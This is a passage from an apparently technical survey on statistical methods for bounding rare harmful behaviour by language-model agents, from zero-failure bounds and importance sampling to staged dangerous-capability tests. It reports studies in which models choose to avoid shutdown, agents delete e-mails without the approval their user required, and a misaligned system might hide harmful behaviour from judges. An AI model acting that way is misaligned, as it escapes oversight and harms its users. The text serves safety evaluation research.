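$$(1-\bar p)^n=\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \bar p=1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

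If the true risk is higher than this limit, the probability of seeing no failures in the sample is below δ, so the method rarely gives a limit that is too low. For large *n*, the limit is close to ln(1/δ)/*n*. At 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, which gives the "rule of three", 3/*n*. At 99 percent confidence, the numerator is about 4.6.

| Sessions, none harmful | Upper limit on risk per session, 95% confidence |
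|---|---|
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 1,050 | 0.29% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The first two rows use the session counts from the tests of Baheri and Wei's shield, for one controller and for all seven together. Limits that hold for all seven controllers at once require a smaller δ for each, 0.05/7, which raises each controller's limit from 2.0 to 3.2 percent.

A risk of 0.29 percent is high for an agent in regular use. Over 1,000 independent sessions, the chance of at least one failure is

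$$1-(1-0.0029)^{1000}\approx 0.945.$$

An agent that has completed 1,050 sessions without a failure may therefore still have a 94.5 percent chance of causing harm in the next thousand. This is because the limit is the per-session risk at which a test of that size would contain a failure 95 percent of the time. If the true risk equals the limit, the chance of at least one failure stays below 5 percent for only the next 17 sessions. The estimated risk is lower if all values of *p* are considered equally plausible before the test. In that case, after *n* clean sessions, the chance that the next *n* are also clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half.

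Large tests are more practical for software agents than for aircraft or reactors, because sessions can run in parallel. Three million ten-minute sessions would take one copy of an agent 57 years, but a thousand copies could finish in three weeks. A target of one in a million may be feasible in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, but a target of one in a billion would take a thousand times as long.

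### When some sessions fail

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to tests that contain failures. If *x* of *n* sessions end in harm, the one-sided upper limit is the risk at which *x* or fewer failures would have a probability of δ:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\bar p^{\,k}(1-\bar p)^{n-k}=\delta.$$

When *x* = 0, only the first term remains, and the equation reduces to the one for a sample with no failures. The table shows how much a few failures weaken the bound at 95 percent confidence.

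| Failures | Limit after 1,050 sessions | Sessions needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.45% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 0.60% | 63,000 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 105,000 |

A two-sided interval also gives a lower limit and allows an error of δ/2 at each end. Nazeri and colleagues use this version, which gives an upper limit of about 3.7/*n* instead of 3/*n* when no failures are observed. Ten failures in 10,000 sessions give an interval from 0.048 to 0.18 percent, so the risk is still uncertain by a factor of almost four.

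As with a log of tool calls, the operator has to fix the sample size in advance. Rerunning a whole test until the result looks good also breaks this rule. If an agent's true risk of failure is 0.29 percent per session, an operator who keeps rerunning a test of 1,050 sessions has a better than even chance of getting a run with no failures within 15 runs, even though the agent never improves.

### Harms that the sample doesn't contain

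Sampled sessions can't show that an unseen trajectory is impossible, just as logs can't rule out an unseen outcome of a tool call. A trajectory with a probability of one in a billion per session will be missing from a sample of a million sessions 99.9 percent of the time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a small sample can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, first generating one answer per request by always choosing the most probable next token, then sampling 10,000 answers per request. Microsoft's Phi-4 responded harmfully to 1.0 percent of the requests in the first test, but gave at least one harmful answer to 27.1 percent of them in the second. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both went from 1.6 percent in the first test to much higher rates in the second, 74.0 and 63.9 percent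 respectively.

The largest loss in a sample also does not limit the largest possible loss. Agent B from the earlier comparison causes 100 hours of repairs in 0.1 percent of its sessions and none in the rest. A test of 1,000 sessions has a 37 percent chance of including no accidents, in which case the largest observed loss is zero. If sessions are independent and drawn from the same distribution, the chance that the next session after a sample of *n* causes a larger loss than any in the sample is at most 1/(*n* + 1), but that loss can be larger by any amount. To limit the average loss, an operator also needs a cap on losses from another source, such as a payment tool that refuses transfers above a set amount.

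### From the test to the deployment

The limit holds after deployment only if the deployed system is the one that was tested. A new model, prompt or tool version can change *p*, and the old sessions are then evidence only about the old system.

The mix of tasks in the test also has to resemble the mix in real use. Suppose one kind of task makes up 0.1 percent of the test and 5 percent of real use, and the agent causes harm in a tenth of those tasks and in no others. The risk of harm per session is then 0.01 percent in the test and 0.5 percent in real use, fifty times higher. A test of 1,050 sessions would contain about one such task and would probably show no harm.

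The wording of a request alone can change the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst paraphrase. An average over wordings may describe the risk from ordinary users well, but the higher figure applies to an attacker who can try all 25. A fixed sample of requests also can't represent an attacker who keeps changing the request until it works.

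The upper limit on the violation rate also depends on how accurately a person or program judges the sessions. If a judge that notices only 80 percent of violations finds none in 1,050 sessions, the limit is 0.36 percent rather than 0.29 percent. This correction assumes that the judge misses violations at random, but Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system might hide its harmful behaviour. False alarms also raise the limit. In 30,000 safe sessions, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1 percent will report about 30 violations, and unless somebody reviews them, the limit is 0.14 percent instead of 0.01 percent.

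The definition of a violation also affects the result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts how many failures a deployment will have by multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. It repeats the calculation for several definitions of "failure" because the prediction is proportional to the measured rate. At a failure rate of 0.29 percent, a million sessions would contain 2,900 failures.

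### Dependence within and between sessions

Each session counts as one trial, so the calls within it can influence one another without invalidating the count.

Dependence between calls prevents an operator from substituting many short sessions for fewer long ones. A thousand clean sessions of ten calls contain as many calls as 20 clean sessions of 500. The 20 long sessions support an upper limit of 13.9 percent on the probability of failure in another 500-call session. The short sessions would support the same limit if all calls were independent and equally risky, but an agent that goes wrong only after call 100 would never fail in a ten-call session.

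Dependence between sessions is more damaging. Suppose a faulty server setting is present on one day in ten, chosen at random, and makes every session that day end in harm. An operator who runs all 1,050 sessions on one day has a 90 percent chance of seeing no harm and reporting a limit of 0.29 percent, when the long-run risk is 10 percent. If the operator instead runs 35 sessions on each of 30 days, the chance of seeing no harm is only 4 percent. That result would support a limit of 9.5 percent on the share of bad days, the same limit as 30 independent trials.

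Repeating the same task also adds little evidence about other tasks. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* collects 9,000 answers from each model, but from only 90 prompts. If all 9,000 had been safe, that would have been strong evidence about those 90 prompts, but up to 3.3 percent of other prompts could still have been unsafe, even if the 90 were a random sample. To treat sessions as independent, an operator should draw a new task for each, reset the environment and clear any memory the agent keeps.

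Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, doubt that standard sampling bounds apply to language agents. They propose three layers of protection. The first checks a plan against the user's intent and the operator's policy, the second checks that the system may act in the environment, and the third monitors execution. An operator needs session data to estimate how reliable each layer is, but they argue that these data aren't independent, because each step depends on earlier ones and the same instruction can produce different plans.

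Their first reason holds for estimates that count steps, but not for those that count whole sessions. The second seems mistaken, because identical runs can give different results and still be independent draws from one distribution, as throws of a die are. Variation between runs is a problem only if the distribution itself changes, for example after a model update.

Bensalem and colleagues also consider layers that use the same language model, so that one weakness can defeat them all. They conclude that assuming independence then makes the bounds too pessimistic, though still valid. This is right for their design, which counts a session as safe only if every layer does its job, but wrong for a system in which harm requires all the layers to fail at once. If each of three layers in such a system fails in 1 percent of sessions, assuming independence implies that all three fail together in one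 session in a million, but with a shared weakness the rate could be as high as 1 percent.

| Failures | At least one layer fails | All three layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Always together | 1% | 1% |

Assuming that layers fail independently overstates the risk by a factor of three if any single failure causes harm, and understates it by a factor of 10,000 if harm requires every layer to fail. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) gives a related example with repeated attempts. If a hidden condition has probability *r*, and every attempt succeeds when it holds and fails when it doesn't, two successes in a row have probability *r* rather than *r*². An operator can avoid assuming independence by testing the complete system, because the count of harmful sessions then includes the effect of any correlation between layers.

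### Sampling from a more dangerous agent

Importance sampling makes harm more frequent in the test and then corrects for the change. The operator draws outputs from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, the proposal *Q*, and gives each output *x* a weight equal to its probability under the real model *P* divided by its probability under *Q*. With *h*(*x*) = 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for others, the estimate is

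$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 under the real model and 0.1 under the unsafe one, so its weight, the ratio of the two, is 0.001. If we sample 500 answers from the unsafe model, about 50 will be harmful, and the estimate will be 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001. Its standard error is about 13 percent of that value. Plain sampling would need more than half a million answers for the same precision.

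The average of such estimates over many tests equals the true probability if the unsafe model used for sampling can produce every harmful output that the real model can. A single test may still mislead. Suppose a second harmful answer also has a probability of 0.0001 under the real model but only one in a million under the unsafe model. A test of 500 samples misses this answer 99.95 percent of the time, and the estimate is then about half the true risk, with a misleadingly small standard error. In the rare test that includes the answer, its weight of 100 pushes the estimate to about 20 percent.

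Angell and colleagues build their proposals by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that points from harmless towards harmful examples. They then reduce the mismatch with the real model, either by mixing the two models' probabilities for each token or by switching to the real model after a set number of tokens. An automatic search over these settings picks the proposal predicted to give the least noisy estimates. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from plain sampling. It also worked for estimating rates of flattery and invented facts, with a larger advantage for the rarer behaviour.

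The comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest harms. One of the published estimates is 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single answers to single requests.

Angell and colleagues outline an extension to longer exchanges that multiplies one factor per turn to get the weight. Tool results need no factor if the tools respond the same way to both models. But products of many factors are unstable. If each factor is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, the average squared weight after 500 calls is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, and the effective sample size is roughly 1/145 of the number of sessions sampled. The operator would also have to let an unsafe agent act, which is reasonable only in a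 sandbox whose tools behave like the real ones.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting needs a score that rises as a run approaches the rare event. For increasing score levels *L*₁ to *L*ₖ, the last of which marks the event itself, the probability factorizes:

$$\Pr[s\ge L_K]=\Pr[s\ge L_1]\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr[s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}].$$

An event with a probability of one in a million may consist of six stages, each with a one in ten chance of being reached from the one before. The software starts with a batch of samples, discards those that don't reach the first stage, copies the survivors to refill the batch, varies the copies at random, and repeats the process for the next stage. In ideal conditions, batches of 1,000 would estimate the probability with a standard error of about 23 percent of its value from 6,000 samples, while plain sampling would need over 18 million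 for the same precision.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimate the probability that a particular token is the model's top choice for the next token, which ranges from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ over random inputs. Importance sampling over input texts often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, and so returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu therefore search among the model's internal activations, which vary continuously and are easier to change in small steps.

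The method requires a statistical model of which activations are typical, and its estimate is unbiased only if that model is correct. It had less bias than the strongest competitor, which tended to overestimate, but the competitor could do better when the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. An operator who needs an upper bound on irreversible harm may reasonably prefer the method that errs on the high side. Neither method gives a certified bound, because neither limits the error in its estimate.

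For an agent, splitting would mean copying a session and its environment when its danger score rises. Tests that start from intermediate stages use a related idea. Splitting works poorly if harm can occur without the score rising first. For example, if an agent's first unusual act is to delete a database, the software has no earlier point at which to copy the session.

### Extrapolating from the worst scores

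Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast harms that don't occur in the test at all. They first estimate, for each query, the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query may have a measurable probability of harm even if no sampled answer is harmful. They convert this probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and assume that among the highest scores, the share *S* of queries above a given score follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

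$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger deployments. Along that line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* for the worst query by a constant. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000.

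Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100 to 1,000 queries in the test and up to 90,000 in the simulated deployment. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. In a test closer to agent use, they gave a model 100,000 different system instructions and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of the misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instruction in the test sample had made that choice more likely than not. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended situations.

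These forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that no attacker adapts to the model. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and the forecasts had no error bounds.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that such forecasts were less accurate on real user prompts. They took conversations that a public dataset marks as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

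They point to two assumptions that can fail. The line may bend beyond the tested range, or the test may lack a rare kind of input that produces the worst scores. In one of their experiments, prompts optimized to extract a password made up 0.32 percent of the inputs. If inputs are independent, a test of 44 inputs has an 87 percent chance of containing none of these prompts, while a deployment of 891 inputs has a 94 percent chance of containing at least one. Refitting the line can't correct for a missing kind of input, because the test contains no information about it.

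Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. When they trained without a safeguard against raising the risk, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

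A test by Angell and colleagues gave more favourable results, but it was easier. They estimated the risk of 30 percent of their paraphrased requests and accurately predicted the worst case among the other 70 percent. Because they split the paraphrases at random, versions of the same request could appear in both groups, so the result is weak evidence about new kinds of request.

### Time until the first unsafe output

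*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts how many outputs a model can produce for a given prompt before one is unsafe. If each output is independently unsafe with probability 0.001, the first 105 are all safe with 90 percent probability, so 106 is a valid 90 percent lower bound on the position of the first unsafe output.

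For most prompts, no unsafe output appears before the sampling budget runs out. Davidov and colleagues treat these cases like patients who are still alive when a medical study ends. The number of outputs needed to see an unsafe one is unknown, but it is larger than the number sampled. They train a model to predict a bound on this number for each prompt, then use a separate set of prompts to adjust the bounds until they hold often enough. The number of outputs to sample for each prompt may depend on the prompt, but not on what the outputs contain.

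The guarantee holds however the outputs for one prompt depend on each other, even if an attacker revises the request after each refusal. But the prompts and the way each sequence unfolds must follow the same distribution in calibration and in use. An attacker with a new strategy would break this assumption.

Reliability is also an average over prompts. If 5 percent of prompts are dangerous, the bound could be wrong for all of them and still hold for 90 percent of prompts overall. An operator who wants the bound to hold for 99.9 percent of prompts needs far more data. Even in the most favourable case under the theorem by Davidov and colleagues, where the budget always reaches the predicted bound, the guarantee is 4.6 percentage points below the chosen level with 10,000 calibration prompts and δ = 0.05. Reducing that shortfall to 0.1 points would take about 21 million prompts.

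## Staged tests and the risk of repeated attempts

Many serious harms take several steps, and when an agent fails at the first step, evaluators learn nothing about how it would perform on the later ones. If a harmful task has four steps and an agent completes each with probability 0.1, it completes the whole task about once in 10,000 sessions, and 90 percent of sessions end at the first step. Evaluators therefore often test each step separately, starting the agent with the earlier steps already complete.

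### Milestones and prepared states

Phuong and colleagues introduced this method in 2024, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They divided a task into ordered milestones and ran the agent several times from a prepared state at the start of each. If *M*ᵢ means that the agent has passed milestone *i* of *k*, the probability of completing the task is

$$\Pr[M_k]=\Pr[M_1]\prod_{i=1}^{k-1}\Pr[M_{i+1}\mid M_i].$$

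Multilevel splitting uses the same factorization, but it copies states that the agent reached by itself, whereas a prepared state may contain a solution that a person wrote for the earlier milestones. Staged tests also help when a complete test cannot be run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that ethical reasons or cost can prevent a complete test.

The product can be too low if the agent has other ways to finish, and in a safety test this is the dangerous kind of error. For example, a programmer can often fix the bugs in a large program in any order, but a list of milestones allows only one. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared staged estimates with complete runs on ten tasks, using 100 complete runs per task and 100 tests per milestone. When a run counted only if the agent passed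 every milestone in order, the 97.5 percent interval around the staged estimate contained the measured success rate for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the interval contained the measured rate for three tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low.

For milestones that the agent never passed, Phuong and colleagues had a human expert go through the model's proposed next steps, from most to least probable, and pick the first that seemed likely to make progress. Whenever the expert chose the *i*-th proposal, the researchers multiplied the estimated chance of success by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). Even choosing the top proposal halves the estimate, so ten such choices reduce it to less than one in a thousand. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated success on every task.

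### What a failed attempt erases

Both methods estimate the chance of one successful pass through the task, but a deployed agent may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study what a clean sheet, a record in which the agent failed every test, implies about a whole campaign of attempts. Success here means passing a dangerous milestone. An attempt is one try at one milestone, and the attempt budget *B* is the total number of tries in the campaign. This budget differs from a horizon because one attempt may take many tool calls.

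The risk depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Under full reset, any failure sends it back to the beginning. Under full retention, it keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the failed attempt. Checkpoints fall between these two cases, since a failure sends the agent back to the last checkpoint.

Suppose that every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. Under full reset, the agent needs *k* successes in a row. Such a run can start at *B* − *k* + 1 places in the campaign, and each run has probability *p*ᵏ, so

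$$\Pr[\text{completion}]\le (B-k+1)\,p^k\approx Bp^k.$$

Under full retention, the *k* successes can come at any time. The number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *B* is a binomial coefficient, which gives

$$\Pr[\text{completion}]\le \binom{B}{k}p^k\approx\frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}.$$

The table shows these bounds for four milestones and *p* = 0.001, along with the bound for a task with one checkpoint halfway.

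| Reset rule | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 5 billion |
| Checkpoint after two milestones | 1 in 210 million | 1 in 51 million |
| Full retention | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 15,000 |

Doubling the budget doubles the risk under full reset but multiplies it by about 16 under full retention.

The approximations become accurate for large *B* and small *p*. Under full reset, *Bp*ᵏ must also be small, so that completing the task remains unlikely. Under full retention, *Bp* must also be small, so that even a single success is unlikely. With *p* = 0.1, four milestones and 100 attempts, *Bp*ᵏ is 0.01, and the full-reset formula gives 1 percent, close to the true risk of 0.9 percent. But *Bp* is 10, and the full-retention formula gives 417, which is impossible for a probability, while the true risk is 99.2 percent.

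For any arrangement of checkpoints, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derive a completion-window bound. The checkpoints divide the milestones into segments, and the agent has to pass each segment in one uninterrupted run. An evaluator chooses *a* of these segments to test. A campaign has *B* − *k* attempts to spare, which can fall before, between or after the final runs through the chosen segments. Counting the possibilities gives

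$$\Pr[\text{completion}]\le\binom{B-k+a}{a}\prod_{i\in E}p_i,$$

where *E* contains the milestones in the chosen segments. The bound assumes nothing about the other milestones, which may be certain successes.

The bound also covers an agent that learns, remembers or takes advice from a user, provided that it meets three domination conditions:

- The agent moves only as the chain of milestones allows. It cannot skip a milestone or take another route, and after a failure it keeps only what the reset rule lets it keep.
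- Every attempt uses up one unit of the budget, although the agent may stop early.
- After every possible history, the next attempt succeeds with probability at most *p*ᵢ, the success rate in tests of that milestone.

### A clean sheet from 2024

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their method to results published by Phuong and colleagues. In the task "Implement paper", Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided tests at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues assumed uniform prior probabilities and reported a 97.5 percent upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the probability of success in a single complete trial. They gave no guarantee for repeated attempts.

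The reanalysis asks how many attempts an agent with this record could make while its risk of completing the task stays at or below 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. It considers every combination of milestone probabilities under which forty failures would have a chance of at least 2.5 percent. If the four probabilities are equal, the highest value allowed is

$$(1-\bar p)^{40}=0.025\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\bar p\approx 0.0881.$$

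The product is also largest when the probabilities are equal, at about 0.00006. Under full reset, the risk is therefore at most (*B* − 3) × 0.00006, which stays below 1 percent up to *B* = 169.

A computer-assisted proof raises this to 185. It divides the probabilities the record leaves open into about 1.3 million boxes and checks a bound on the risk in each. At 186 attempts, the risk can exceed 1 percent. The simple formula is slightly pessimistic because it assumes a successful run can begin at any attempt, when in fact a run can begin only after the previous one has failed.

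Under full retention, the same forty failures support a 1 percent limit for only ten attempts. At the highest equal probability, the risk of completion is 0.8 percent for ten attempts, 1.2 percent for eleven, and over 99.9 percent for 169. A record that supports the 1 percent limit for 169 attempts under the other reset rule is therefore compatible with near-certain completion under full retention.

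Extra testing helps much more under full reset. The table gives the largest budgets covered for four milestones with the same target and confidence level, using the analytic bound for full reset.

| Failed tests per milestone | Full reset | Full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 attempts | 6 attempts |
| 10 | 169 attempts | 10 attempts |
| 20 | 2,427 attempts | 19 attempts |
| 40 | 37,061 attempts | 37 attempts |

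Doubling the number of tests roughly halves the highest probability consistent with the test record at each milestone. This divides the product of four such probabilities by about 16, but under full retention, doubling the tests only offsets a doubling of the attempts.

The two Gemini models are long out of date, and current models are less likely to fail every attempt at a multi-step task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

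### How many tests, and where

An evaluator can also start from a budget and work out how many tests it requires. Let *C* be the binomial coefficient in the completion-window bound, *K* the number of milestones to test and ε the tolerated risk of completion. If every milestone probability equals *r* = (ε/*C*)^(1/*K*), the bound is exactly ε. The number of tests needed at each milestone, all of which the agent must fail, is

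$$n=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-K\ln(1-r)}\right\rceil,$$

where δ is the accepted chance of a misleading record. For a campaign of 1,000 attempts at four milestones, with ε at 1 percent and δ at 2.5 percent, the results are as follows.

| Reset rule | Tests per milestone | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | 16 | 64 |
| Checkpoint after two milestones | 77 | 308 |
| Full retention | 1,316 | 5,264 |

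When the budget is large, increasing it tenfold multiplies these numbers by about 1.8, 3.2 and 10, respectively. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that a million attempts at a tolerated risk of one in 10,000 would require about 1,200 tests in total under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

The best allocation of tests depends on the checkpoints. Suppose a task has three milestones, then a checkpoint, then a fourth milestone. In a long campaign, an agent that reaches the checkpoint can try the last milestone so often that it almost certainly passes, even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. The evaluator therefore learns little about the campaign from failures in tests of the last milestone, and should divide nearly all the tests equally among the first three. At a tolerated risk of one in 10,000 and 97.5 percent confidence, testing only those three starts to require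 fewer tests when the campaign allows about 285 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large budgets and rare completions, every optimal design divides its tests equally among the milestones whose segments remain hard to complete. When a segment is near the point of becoming easy, its milestones still need a smaller share of the tests.

The evaluator has to choose the segments and the number of tests before seeing any results. If the agent passes even one test, this rule gives no certificate. An evaluator who then adds tests until the record looks acceptable needs a different calculation.

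### Agents that keep their progress

The reset rule applies to both the agent and its surroundings. An agent that starts each session with an empty memory may still find files, accounts or permissions left from an earlier session. If the first milestone is write access to production data and the second is deleting the data, an access token left on the machine means the next session starts with the first milestone already reached. At PocketOS, a token was already there when the agent began, so it started partway through the task.

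Software that saves and resumes sessions can retain an agent's progress. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for collecting examples of long computer tasks, such as updating a record, preparing a report and exporting it as a searchable PDF. The system checks each milestone, keeps the work that passed and continues from there, so a late failure doesn't force it to start again. This is useful for office work, but if an agent with a harmful goal ran in the same software, full reset would become nearly full retention.

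Progress can even pass from one model to another. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) had AI agents break into deliberately vulnerable systems. One model used progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved time and money. An evaluator who counts each model's attempts separately, or who resets the model but not the target, would underestimate the risk in such a case.

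Attempts are also harder to separate when an agent works for a long time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes between using a computing budget for one long run, in which the agent can explore and fix its mistakes, and dividing it among several fresh attempts. The full reset assumption fits fresh attempts in clean environments fairly well. Within a long run, the agent usually keeps its files and notes after a mistake, so full retention is the safer assumption.

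For the same milestone probabilities, the risk under full retention is never lower than under the other two rules, so an operator who doesn't know what survives a failure should use the full-retention figure. An operator can also force resets by restoring the environment, deleting the agent's memory and revoking its credentials after each failure. In the 2024 example, reliable resets would raise the covered budget from 10 attempts to 169. Resets can't erase changes outside the operator's control, such as an account the agent has opened with another company.

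Memory causes another problem even if the milestones reset. An agent that remembers an error message may be more likely to succeed on its next try. Tests that always start with an empty memory would miss this improvement, so the success rate they measure would not be a valid limit for later attempts.

### Why average success rates are not enough

Even without learning, the calculation fails if a hidden condition like the one described earlier determines whether all attempts in a campaign succeed or all fail. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use an example task with two milestones, where the agent keeps its progress and may make two attempts.

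Suppose the condition is that an old administrator password still works, which is true in one campaign out of ten. An evaluator who draws a fresh campaign for every test measures a success rate of 10 percent at each milestone. With two milestones, multiplying the rates gives a risk of 1 percent, but the true risk is 10 percent, because a password that works for the first milestone also works for the second. With four milestones and four attempts, the product would be 0.01 percent, but the true risk would still be 10 percent.

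The measured averages are correct, but they don't limit the chance of success after every history. Once the agent has passed the first milestone, the chance that it passes the second is 100 percent, so the limit for the second milestone must also be 100 percent. Using 10 percent for the first milestone and 100 percent for the second gives the right answer.

Staged tests need so few trials because of this condition. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Bishop and Povyakalo's 2020 bound for systems whose parts may fail together in any way. Applied to forty failed tests across four milestones, it limits the probability of a single successful pass to about 9 percent at 97.5 percent confidence, no better than forty failures in tests of the whole task. If the success rates measured in tests hold after every history, the limit is about one in 16,600.

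More tests of the same kind would only measure the 10 percent more precisely, not reveal the problem. An evaluator who suspects a particular common cause can include it in every prepared state, for example by running all the tests with the password active. The effects of causes that nobody has thought of would still be averaged into the results.

### Prepared states and real ones

All of these results also rely on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. It requires the success rate measured from a prepared state to be at least as high as the chance of success from any state the agent reaches at the same milestone in deployment.

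Steps could be harder in a staged test than in a full attempt. An agent that has broken into a server by itself may remember how the network is laid out, while an agent that starts from a prepared state has to work this out again. The prepared solution to the earlier steps may use tools that the agent would not have chosen. The test may also stop too soon. AISI tested models on a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and found that none could complete it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If an evaluator gives each test a small token budget and users later pay for a larger one, the measured success rates may be too low.

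Small errors of this kind have large effects because the bound multiplies the milestone probabilities. If every probability were twice as high in deployment as the test record allows, the bound for 169 attempts under full reset would rise from 1 to 16 percent.

The tests can't check the transport assumption, because every result comes from a prepared state. A direct check would compare these states with ones the agent reached unaided. But if the agent failed every test of the first milestone, nobody has seen it reach the second one unaided, so the comparison is impossible. The results of Højmark and colleagues are a reason for caution, although much of the underestimation they found came from alternative routes, which violate the first domination condition rather than the transport assumption.

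The assumption only has to hold in one direction, so an evaluator can be cautious by making the tests easier than deployment. The prepared states could include helpful notes, working credentials and a generous token budget. If the agent still fails every time, the bound is more credible. If it succeeds, the evaluator can no longer base the bound on a record with no successes, but has found a milestone that the agent can pass with help.

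## What observed long sessions show and how results are reported

Complete sessions can test assumptions that tests from prepared states leave untested. In 2026, researchers published controlled experiments on long sessions, and evaluators disclosed several incidents in which agents acted outside their assigned tasks. Some of these results contradict assumptions behind the safety bounds, and several show how much information a headline rate can leave out.

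### Rules stated long before

A user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and to get approval before deleting any e-mail, and the agent complies. After many harmless, unrelated exchanges, the user asks it to resume the clean-up without repeating the rule, and the agent starts deleting e-mails without approval. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, call this failure GHOST, for "Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns".

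The benchmark, SCARBench, contains 103 scenarios that involve devices and calendars, finance, e-mail, files, network requests or scripts. Each scenario has four versions, for a total of 412. The history before the resumed task is either short or long, and the user either repeats the rule when resuming the task or leaves it in the history. Even the long histories contain only about 6,000 tokens, over 56 to 160 turns.

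A program classifies each run from the tool calls and the final state of the environment. A completed task counts as unsafe if either breaks the rule. A GHOST event requires a matched pair of runs with long histories, in which the agent completes the task safely when the user repeats the rule and unsafely when the user doesn't. Each model ran every version five times. The first four columns of figures give the share of runs that ended in an unsafe completion.

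| Model | Short, repeated | Short, not repeated | Long, repeated | Long, not repeated | GHOST events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% | 8.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% | 27.8% |
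| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 8.5% |

GPT-5.5 broke the rule more often only when the history was long and the user had not repeated the rule at the end. Llama-3.1-8B often broke the rule after a long history even when the user had just repeated it. The GHOST rate leaves out such cases, so it understates how unsafe that model was.

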